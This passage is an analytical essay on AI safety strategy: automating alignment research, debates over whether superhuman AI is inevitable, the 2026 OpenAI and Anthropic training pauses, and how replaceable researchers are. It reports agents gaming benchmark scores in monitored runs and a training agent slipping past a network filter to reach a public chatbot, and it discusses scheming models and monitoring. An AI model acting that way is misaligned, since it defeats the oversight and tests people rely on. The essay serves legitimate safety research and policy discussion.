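The waiting argument is especially important for safety work, because a leading plan for making superhuman AI safe relies on AI to do much of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. People build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and check that the agents are not *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden goal. They use these agents to gather evidence that the next generation is safe, then repeat this with each new generation.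 Once the agents are better than people at every relevant task, they take over the main responsibility for the research.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues for aiming at an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one is at most as hard as building a safe superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. It may also be necessary, because if AI greatly speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce humans, they will probably run out of time.

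Pistillo and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research find that in AI companies' research, AI now does nearly all the execution, such as writing code, and most of the review, while people still make the main decisions. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The companies expect AI to be developing its own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

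If the plan works, AI may soon do far more safety research than people ever have. According to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, some people conclude from this that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time" and that today's work is marginal. The post says this reasoning has some logic, but suggests that people who hold this view may be short of ideas.

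How much today's research will matter depends on how it combines with what AI does later. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers each do one human year's worth of work. If a person spends this year on a result that only adds to that total, the gain is one year of work, or 0.01%. If the person instead builds a test that makes all the AI researchers 1% more productive, the gain is 100 years. The figures are invented, but they show why, when AI may soon do research, we should discount a finished result much more than something later researchers will use.

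### Applying the discount consistently

People sometimes apply this discount to other fields but not to their own. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* responds to a common argument against research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). According to that argument, human research on s-risks now would achieve little, because people can leave it to aligned AI if alignment succeeds and will have little hope of shaping the future if it fails.

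DiGiovanni replies that AI companies plan to delegate alignment research too, arguably including its hardest parts. It may be fairly easy to align models on tasks people can check, and companies would do this anyway to get useful work out of them. Limited models that pose little danger could then help with tasks people can't check. Anyone who finds this plausible should discount much of today's human alignment research as well. The same goes for capabilities work, which companies are at least as eager to automate.

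It can be consistent to discount some fields more than others, though. Nobody can safely delegate research to an AI without reason to trust it, so some alignment work has to come first, while much s-risk research could come later. DiGiovanni accepts that alignment work is probably more likely to make a difference, but thinks people overstate the gap. Some s-risk work may also be urgent, because an AI's tendency to get into destructive conflicts could depend on how people set it up early on.

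### What has to come before the handover

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all remaining alignment research, building that AI is the last piece of alignment research they do. They can't leave that piece to the AI, because they need to find out whether the AI is trustworthy.

DiGiovanni gives three more reasons for people to do some of the work now. They need practice to recognise good research and to provide examples for training AI. They also learn how hard the problem is, perhaps early enough to argue against deploying certain kinds of AI. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, an early mistake could carry through to all later generations. Carlsmith likewise worries about a shortage of data, because alignment is a young field with few good examples and few experts to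 give feedback.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why people might misjudge whether an AI is ready. Someone has to combine all the evidence into an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming, and two parts of that job are especially hard to check. One is deciding how much an indirect test, such as one for honesty, reveals, since researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm. The other is allowing for results that could all be wrong for the same reason.

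A small calculation shows how much the second problem matters. Suppose a model initially seems equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten papers each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times as high, even if nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

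Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make this problem worse even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Copies of one model share training data and blind spots, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment an error could go unnoticed until a dangerous model is released.

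Work on these problems has a deadline, so a head start can matter more than usual. Suppose the handover is equally likely to happen at any time in 2027 or 2028, and tools double in speed every 12 months. A project that would take 36 months at today's speed has a 19% chance of being ready in time if it starts in January 2027, and no chance if it starts a year later. For a six-month project, the chances are 79% and 38%. Starting the larger project a year earlier finishes it only about five months sooner, which would be a small gain on an ordinary project but here could decide whether the work is of any use. Shorter projects are more likely to be ready in time, so it also helps to break a large project into pieces that are useful separately.

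The deadline may come before AI reaches its full ability. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt recommends handing over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires, so the tests need to be ready when the first suitable model arrives. Redwood Research expects people to rely on AI for some tasks well before they hand over everything.

### What to start and what to leave

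AI can already do some safety research well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude agents ten problems that already have public benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and built on those that scored best. The best methods greatly reduced the problems and also worked on larger models.

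Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, this cost roughly $130 in model fees, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The comparison was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, someone planning to spend a year on a new training method for a problem where progress is well measured should expect competition from cheap AI agents.

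The study makes a better case for building benchmarks. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, so each problem needed several good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI searches for methods, and people then refine the most promising ones. The agents also needed supervision, since monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

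David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) makes a similar division, sorting research into four kinds. In March, he expected AI to take over nearly all clearly specified work, such as running a known test on a new model, within six to 12 months, followed by open-ended technical work. He thought that within 18 months AI would at most double the speed of turning a vague worry into a precise question, and that choosing research directions would probably be automated last. He therefore advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out specified work, and to support those with good judgement about what to study.

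The order in which he expected research tasks to be automated is more useful than his dates. He tentatively expected AI to automate well-specified mathematics six to 12 months later than machine-learning experiments, but he noted that the best model's score on a set of research-level mathematics problems had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months. If AI's judgement improves as quickly, people who specialise in choosing research directions may have less time than he thought.

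Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety. Wehner scored five areas of each on how easily AI could speed them up, and capabilities averaged 6.45 out of 10 against 5.21 for safety. The scores are rough, since they come from about a week's thought and chatbot ratings. Safety trailed most on feedback, because its researchers often can't tell whether they have made progress. If the forecast is right, waiting is riskier in safety than the formula suggests, because the tools for safety work will improve more slowly than the models it is meant to make safe.

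Wehner recommends that safety researchers build benchmarks, publish their failed experiments and write detailed proposals for AI to carry out, and that they leave work that is mostly engineering until later. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also favours writing proposals in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). But in experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Proposals are therefore probably worth writing mainly for problems that have no good benchmark, where an agent can't use a score to guide its work.

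Hobbhahn also wants researchers to build pipelines for jobs such as testing and monitoring models, designed to improve as soon as someone plugs in a new model. He expects AI that matches top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still thinks it is worth doing, because a head start of a few months would let people use each model to make the next one safer. Such a pipeline does well on the bitter lesson part of Sohl-Dickstein's rubric because it gets better with every new model.

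Bowkis and colleagues suggest several projects for people who want to work on the handover itself. In one, an AI hides errors in a collection of research papers and a team of people and AI agents tries to find them, which would show what kinds of error get past review. In another, non-experts use AI to judge work that is hard for them but easy for a specialist to judge, so that researchers can measure which checking methods help. A third tests whether agents can combine predictions about related events without treating the events as independent. Researchers can run small versions of all three with today's models.

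## Is superhuman AI inevitable?

A safety project that has to be ready before superhuman AI arrives will have a better chance if people can delay the arrival. Many people think they can't, because they regard superhuman AI as inevitable. The word can mean any of five things:

1. Someone will build superhuman AI at some time.
2. It will exist by a given date, such as 2030.
3. It will take a given form, such as agents that replace workers instead of tools that help them.
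4. Given companies or countries will own it.
5. It will have given results, such as great wealth or human extinction.

The first claim can be true while the other four remain open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to accept the first and treat the others as open. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which he called the passage humanity is entering "both turbulent and inevitable". But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

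The first claim also matters least to anyone deciding what to do now. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) points out that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity. People don't treat the fact that they will die someday as a reason to die today.

A calculation shows how much the first claim leaves open. If each year without superhuman AI carries a 15% chance that someone builds it, the chance that it arrives before 2030 is about the same as the illustrative 40%. Now suppose that new rules halve the yearly chance.

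| Chance that superhuman AI exists within | 15% a year | 7.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 39% | 21% |
| 10 years | 80% | 54% |
| 100 years | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Superhuman AI is almost certain within a century with or without the rules, but the rules raise the average wait from about seven years to about 13. They also raise a five-year safety project's chance of finishing in time from 44% to 68%.

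### The case that technology follows a fixed course

Barnett and colleagues base their case for inevitability partly on inventions that more than one person made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method that industry still uses to make aluminium. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer gave notice of an almost identical design. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937.

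The sociologist Robert K. Merton considered it normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and thought that the discoveries made only once needed explaining. Large language models seem to fit this pattern. Judging by the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

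Their second kind of evidence is that separate civilisations came up with similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed independently of Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated farms, street grids, the number zero, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will eventually find.

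Barnett and colleagues also list failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but couldn't stop Protestantism from growing. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept that a society can give up a technology that has a good substitute, but they think prevention fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can match.

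They believe that AI that can replace workers is a technology of this kind. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. A country that refused to use such machines would soon fall far behind the others.

If the argument is right, people can delay a powerful technology but can't give it up altogether. Barnett and colleagues had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because their company, Mechanize, sold training material for the kind of agent they call inevitable. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but the evidence could still be good.

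### What the historical evidence leaves open

Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that no single inventor was necessary, and individual AI researchers may not be necessary either. If Bell had died in 1875, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law and for the same customers, so comparing them can't show what would have happened if their society had decided against telephones.

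A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out everything that people could have built but didn't. Luke Drago gives examples in *Technocalvinism*. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and the Maya built a paved road more than 60 miles long but had no carts to run on it. The Greeks made a mechanical calculator for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex for about 1,500 years. Some historians say that wheels were of little use without animals to pull a cart, but Drago replies that people could have pushed one.

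Wheeled transport did reach Mexico in the end, so Barnett and colleagues could say that these cases only show delay. But then their theory is no help in predicting whether superhuman AI will arrive in 2028 or 2060, because it allows very long delays. Writing, one of their examples of convergence, appeared in Mesoamerica more than 2,000 years after it appeared in Mesopotamia.

The effects of a technology also depend on the society that uses it. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but written Chinese needs thousands of characters, so making a set of type took far more work than for the Latin alphabet. Movable type therefore had much larger effects in Europe.

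The results of a technology can even depend on one person. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Reporting an attack might have started a nuclear war. The incident is evidence that a technology's results can remain undecided for decades after people build it. It doesn't undermine the claim that people will eventually build any powerful technology, because nuclear weapons would have existed whatever Petrov did. Moments like Petrov's are rare, though, and hard to recognise in advance.

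*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described technological determinist, makes a similar argument using the British Empire as an example. Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. By the same reasoning, even if full automation is certain, hurrying towards it leaves less time to prepare and so increases all its risks. The post acknowledges that delay also means some children will die whom faster progress would have saved.

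### Can people choose which technology comes first?

Drago's alternative is *differential technological development*, which means speeding up safer or more useful technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. The best example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power were once too expensive to compete with coal, but governments and investors supported them until they could.

This example exposes a weakness in Barnett and colleagues' argument about substitutes. Coal had no good substitute for a long time, and then people deliberately created one. If people could also make tools that help workers and can compete with AI agents that replace them, the lack of a substitute today wouldn't have to be permanent.

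Drago is less convincing about whether such tools could stay competitive. A task that has to wait for a person can go no faster than that person, as the example about a thousand rooms illustrates. Drago hopes that people equipped with AI can exploit the weaknesses of AI working alone, but those weaknesses are shrinking quickly. Drago also thinks the opportunity may be short, because people need wages to pay for the tools that keep them employed. So the order of development may remain undecided for some years without changing the eventual outcome.

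AI's history gives some support to the idea that people's choices affect when advances arrive. Google published the transformer when it could have kept it secret, and donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. Most people at OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed, but the company released it anyway and set off an investment boom. Drago concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer. They probably brought it closer, but "decades" seems too high, because chips were getting cheaper regardless and another group could have found the transformer within a few years.

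### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and human cloning

People on both sides of the debate cite nuclear power. Opposition and regulation nearly ended reactor construction in the United States, although the technology worked and was valuable. Other countries kept building, and more than 400 reactors still operate worldwide. The restraint was therefore local, and it delayed nuclear power without preventing it. Barnett and colleagues give even this limited restraint little weight because coal and gas can do the same job. They are right that nuclear power was an easy case for restraint, since a country that gave up reactors did not give its rivals a decisive advantage.

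They consider nuclear weapons a fairer comparison, because nothing else is as powerful and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Governments failed to prevent the technology, but they had great influence over who owned it and what the owners did with it. Borretti notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia once wanted nuclear weapons but have none. Only nine countries have them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

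AI may be harder to contain in this way. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and hide, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. Training a new frontier model still takes enormous data centres, so governments could limit who trains one more easily than they could recover a stolen copy.

Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case to explain. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and 30 years later nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues accept this as a counterexample, but they argue that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage, so people have had little reason to break the rules. AI that speeds up research can give an advantage within months, so the temptation to break rules is much stronger.

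This explanation is reasonable, but 30 years of restraint is very long by the standards of AI forecasts. Even a six-year delay would give a student starting now time to finish a five-year doctorate and use it for a year. People who need more time for safety research don't have to show that humanity could go without superhuman AI forever.

Silk was valuable and had no equal substitute, yet China kept the method of making it from spreading west for centuries after it became a major export. Smugglers finally brought silkworm eggs to the Byzantine Empire in about 550. The secret got out, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but China had kept it for far longer than any AI policy would need to last. But knowledge travelled slowly then, while an AI researcher today can take it to a competitor by changing jobs.

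Many controls also failed when rival states had no good way to agree on a rule and check that others obeyed it. For example, a Catholic king could not censor a printer in Geneva. If governments become better at coordinating, these old failures will be a weaker guide. But governments may not improve quickly enough. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb.

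### How many companies would have to agree?

Borretti argues that the industry is too concentrated for superhuman AI to be inevitable within five or ten years. In August 2026, Borretti counted two frontier companies, both in the same city, which had to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move slightly ahead. The same few researchers kept moving between the leading companies, and only the United States and China were competing. Those researchers are so scarce that Meta, according to Drago, offered one a billion dollars and reportedly had to add half a billion more.

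More than two companies are now at the frontier, because Google DeepMind has caught up. Amodei describes "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. But even counting Google and the leading Chinese companies, a government trying to limit frontier training would have far fewer people and organisations to watch than a government trying to stop the copying of books or encryption software.

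How long a pause delays superhuman AI depends on how many companies pause together. If the leading company stops for *p* months and its nearest rival is *g* months behind, the most advanced AI in the world is delayed by roughly the smaller of *p* and *g*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a two-year pause by the leader alone delays the most advanced AI by about three months. The delay might be a little longer if the rival has been copying the leader's methods. If every American company paused, the limit on the delay would be how far behind the Chinese companies were.

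Borretti thinks China could agree to stop, because a catastrophe would destroy China too. Amodei opposes a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. They disagree about the danger as well as about China. A government has a strong reason to win the race if it expects superhuman AI to be manageable, but no reason if it expects it to be fatal.

In September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety. Donald Trump, who considers fears about AI overblown, then told journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

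### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. SmarterX's *openai pauses frontier ai training* reports that one reason was early evidence that a coming model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that both companies were taking precautions without stopping.

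The second pause followed an accident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again.

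On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

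They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has the same weakness as pretraining loss, because a company could use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable without coming closer to the limit.

The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

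A waiting period matters most if AI is building its own successors faster and faster. Suppose the first new generation takes 120 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations take 240 days, and the last takes less than six hours. If a 14-day wait is added to each generation, each takes at least two weeks and all ten take 380 days. A 60-day wait raises the total to 840 days, and a 90-day wait to 1,140. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue research during each wait.

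### Do the pauses show that speed is a choice?

The pauses show that a company can slow part of its work for weeks and remain among the leaders, though Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, which is weak evidence that investors did not punish the company for waiting.

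Nobody has shown that the whole industry can slow down for years. Each company chose to pause and decided when to resume. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, and the first covered only some of its training. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, the company would have to stop improving them for about half of each year to return to its old average pace.

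Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14. The Straits Times presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei says the wait may become longer. If every competitor had to wait 60 days, Anthropic could do so without falling behind, so the pace depends on a joint decision by the companies or their governments.

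A law could make that decision for all American companies at once. Amodei wants one that includes speed limits on self-improving AI, although he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Lotz, calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift. A bill to suspend AI development, such as the temporary ban Coxon hopes for, would go much further than either company's proposal. It would also be a much harder test of whether people can choose the speed of development, because it would have to hold when a company or a rival country had a strong reason to go ahead.

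### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

People have been predicting unstoppable technological acceleration for more than a century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity, a change too rapid and deep for people to see beyond, was inevitable. He admitted that nobody could yet predict how it would happen.

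In 1993, Vinge added a social reason, arguing that superhuman machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Unlike reasons based on the growth of coal extraction or computing power, this one depends partly on what people believe about each other. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in AI's transformative power itself creates pressure to build it first.

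Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and one of them values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 10 | 1 |
| **Race** | 8 | 4 |

If q is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10q + (1−q) on average, and racing is worth 8q + 4(1−q). Slowing down is better only if q is above 60%. If both companies have these payoffs and each thinks the other will probably race, both will race and feel that events proved them right. With the same technology, both will slow down if each is confident that the other will.

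Belief makes no difference if winning alone is worth more than slowing down together. If the 8 is changed to 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, so only an enforced rule could slow the companies down. Altman and Brockman say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, which suggests values closer to those in the first table. But a company that secretly had the second set of values would have good reason to say the same thing. An enforced rule would work in either case, so the details about checks and penalties missing from OpenAI's proposal are especially important.

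Belief in inevitability also affects which options people consider. Borretti says that an executive who thinks superhuman AI is certain will want to build it first, and a security official will want to beat China. A safety researcher will look for a way to make it go well and may never ask whether people should prevent it. People won't find a way to prevent it unless someone looks for one. However, Borretti makes a similar mistake about the consequences of superhuman AI by asserting that no law or institution could protect people once the economy no longer needed their labour. A person who accepts that this outcome is inevitable will stop looking for such protections.

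Anthropic's strategy shows how hard it can be to compete without encouraging a race. Amodei wants other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices in order to attract staff and customers. He says this works best if Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too, and that the safety practices they copy are still badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can also set an example, though with less influence. Anthropic might therefore lose less by giving up the lead than its strategy implies.

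Drago sees the same effect in recruitment. Mechanize needed engineers, who are scarce, and an engineer who thinks full automation is inevitable has one less reason to refuse the job. If enough engineers take such jobs for that reason, full automation will come sooner, even if none of them could have changed the date alone.

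## How much does one researcher's work change if others would do it anyway?

One more engineer at an AI company probably changes the arrival date of superhuman AI by a few hours. The exceptions are people who have an idea or make a decision that others would have missed for a long time. Estimating one person's effect requires knowing how much faster the whole field moves with one more worker and how much of that worker's output someone else would have supplied.

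### The surgeon and the next candidate

Replaceability was one of the first ideas that 80,000 Hours promoted after its founding in 2012. The organization's example was a surgeon who appears to save 100 lives by performing 100 operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who would have saved many of the same patients. The surgeon's counterfactual impact is therefore less than 100 lives.

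The example doesn't show how much less difference a worker makes when someone else would do the job anyway. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact was typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It withdrew that emphasis in 2015. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* includes an apology from 80,000 Hours, because the simple version of the argument may have discouraged people from joining organisations that do a lot of good, including 80,000 Hours itself.

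The simple version goes wrong in several ways. An employer that loses its first choice may find nobody suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. If it does find someone, that person may be much worse at the job, since employers often say they struggle to hire. The successor may also have different values, which matters in a job with a lot of discretion, such as deciding which dangerous abilities to test for before a release. And a candidate who misses out on the post goes and works somewhere else. With all this included, the difference one person makes is

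own output − p × successor's output in the post + p × successor's output elsewhere

where p is the chance that someone else would have filled the post. Suppose a researcher would produce 10 units of work and has a 70% chance of being replaced by someone who would produce 8 in that post or 5 elsewhere. Comparing the two people directly gives a difference of 2. The full sum gives 10 − 5.6 + 3.5, or 7.9.

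In AI, a candidate whom one company turns away often goes to work for a rival. The first company might get nearly the same work whichever of two candidates it hires, but the field as a whole gains most of an extra researcher's work because both end up working in AI. That gain shrinks if the rival turns away someone else as a result.

80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't make the hire. If the answer is unclear, 80,000 Hours recommends relying on things that are easier to judge, such as how well the person suits the job. Someone who suits it unusually well is probably hard to replace.

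### How many jobs does one more applicant add?

Software engineer Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, raises three objections to the idea that someone else will always do the work. First, some firms hire everyone who meets their standard (Kuhn's example is the trading firm Jane Street), so a new recruit takes nobody's place. Second, even at firms with limited openings, an extra applicant pushes pay down slightly, which leads firms to hire more people. Third, hiring is so opaque that outsiders can rarely work out what would have happened otherwise.

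The second objection can be made exact. In the standard model of supply and demand, one extra applicant raises the number of people employed by

e_d / (e_s + e_d)

When pay falls by 1%, firms increase hiring by e_d percent and the supply of workers shrinks by e_s percent. If the two are equal, each new applicant adds half a worker. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8.

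Paul Christiano replied there too, and doubted that any firm's hiring standard is fixed. As more people enter a field, its firms can be choosier, so a new recruit does eventually displace someone. He also thought that when we know little about a particular firm, the supply-and-demand answer is a better starting point than assuming that each recruit adds one whole worker. That seems right, and it makes half a worker per recruit a reasonable default. The figure may be higher for the few researchers whose skills are so scarce that AI companies hire every one they can get.

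### An estimate in hours

The following estimate is an illustration, and both of its main inputs are assumptions. Suppose the world has 5,000 comparable frontier AI researchers, and that progress goes 0.4% faster for each 1% more labour. (The gain is less than 1% because progress also depends on chips.) One more person adds 0.02% to the labour and 0.008% to the speed. Over three years, that brings progress forward by

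1,096 days × 0.00008 ≈ 0.09 days

or about two hours.

| Researcher | If nobody would have replaced the work | If others would have done half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.1 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Ten times as productive | 21 hours | 10.5 hours |

Other reasonable assumptions about how much labour contributes to AI progress give similar answers. In Cotra's analysis of METR's result, labour accounts for half of what drives software progress. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, 1% more labour makes progress 0.25% faster, and the average researcher's three years of work move it forward by 1.3 hours. The size of the field affects the answer more. With 1,000 comparable researchers, the original estimate of two hours rises to about ten, and with 20,000 it falls to half an hour.

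The estimate also assumes that the field keeps the time it has gained. The field would lose some of that time if the next advance had to wait for a data centre whose opening date hadn't changed.

One person's share of research shrinks as AI does more of it. Suppose AI already does nine times as much research as the 5,000 people do. A person who adds only their own labour then adds one part in 50,000, and three years of that labour are worth 13 minutes. People who direct AI agents may lose less, if their company has more chips than staff who can use them well. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) says that coding agents are making good ideas more valuable compared with good execution. If so, the average engineer's contribution should shrink faster than that of someone with unusually good ideas.

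### Why a few hours can matter

Superhuman AI would affect everyone, so a small change in when it arrives would have a large total effect. Two hours for each of 8 billion people is about 1.8 million years of human life. If superhuman AI made everyone's life 1% better, getting it two hours sooner would be worth about 18,000 years of life. An engineer who expects it to go well could reasonably be proud of speeding it up by that much.

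For an engineer who puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at 50%, a two-hour delay saves an expected 960,000 years of life. If the average person would otherwise live another 40 years, that is about as much as reducing the chance of disaster by three in a million would save. Counting future generations would make reducing the risk far more valuable than the delay, because a short delay does little for them.

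On these figures, an engineer who makes an AI company even slightly safer could outweigh the harm of speeding it up, and one who makes it slightly less safe could do much more harm than you would estimate from the hours alone. But nobody can measure a change of three in a million, so people can easily persuade themselves that their work makes the company safer.

### Was the transformer waiting to be found?

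An average doesn't show the rare contributions that matter most. The transformer is the best example because people have studied closely how early it could have appeared.

Patel reports that Sholto Douglas thinks the transformer could have appeared in 2015 instead of 2017. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already published its central idea, attention, in a 2014 paper on translation. According to Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?*, Bahdanau was partly inspired by school translation exercises, in which the eyes move back and forth between two texts. The group rushed to publish because it knew researchers at Google were ahead with a much larger system.

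The hardware was probably good enough to train a transformer by 2015. Bahdanau's system ran on one graphics processor (GPU), while Google's rival system used eight. Google's team later trained the original transformer on eight newer GPUs in three and a half days, so demonstrating it apparently didn't take much computing power. Josephson says in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a key question is whether the most important algorithmic advances need a lot of computing power to demonstrate.

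But having the parts doesn't mean the combination was obvious. Bahdanau believes attention was inevitable once GPUs were fast enough, but admits he didn't foresee that it could become a model's core operation. Gwern, in *You could have invented Transformers*, explains the design through an imaginary history because the real one took a huge amount of trial and error. A design that looks easy to reach in hindsight may have come after hundreds of failed attempts.

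If Douglas is right, the transformer's inventors were less replaceable than the usual story of inevitable discovery suggests. An idea that went unused for two years in a field full of capable people might have gone unused for longer without them. Suppose the chance of discovery was the same each year, the average wait was two years, and Google's team accounted for a third of the chance. Without the team, everyone else would have taken an average of three more years after 2017. One example is far too little to establish such a rate, and the field's rapid growth would have shortened the wait, but a delay of a year or more is believable.

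Delaying the transformer by a year would have delayed superhuman AI by less than a year. Researchers would have continued to improve older designs, and chips would have kept getting cheaper. According to Patel, better data has contributed more to pretraining since 2019 than better designs have. Data improves through many separate pieces of work.

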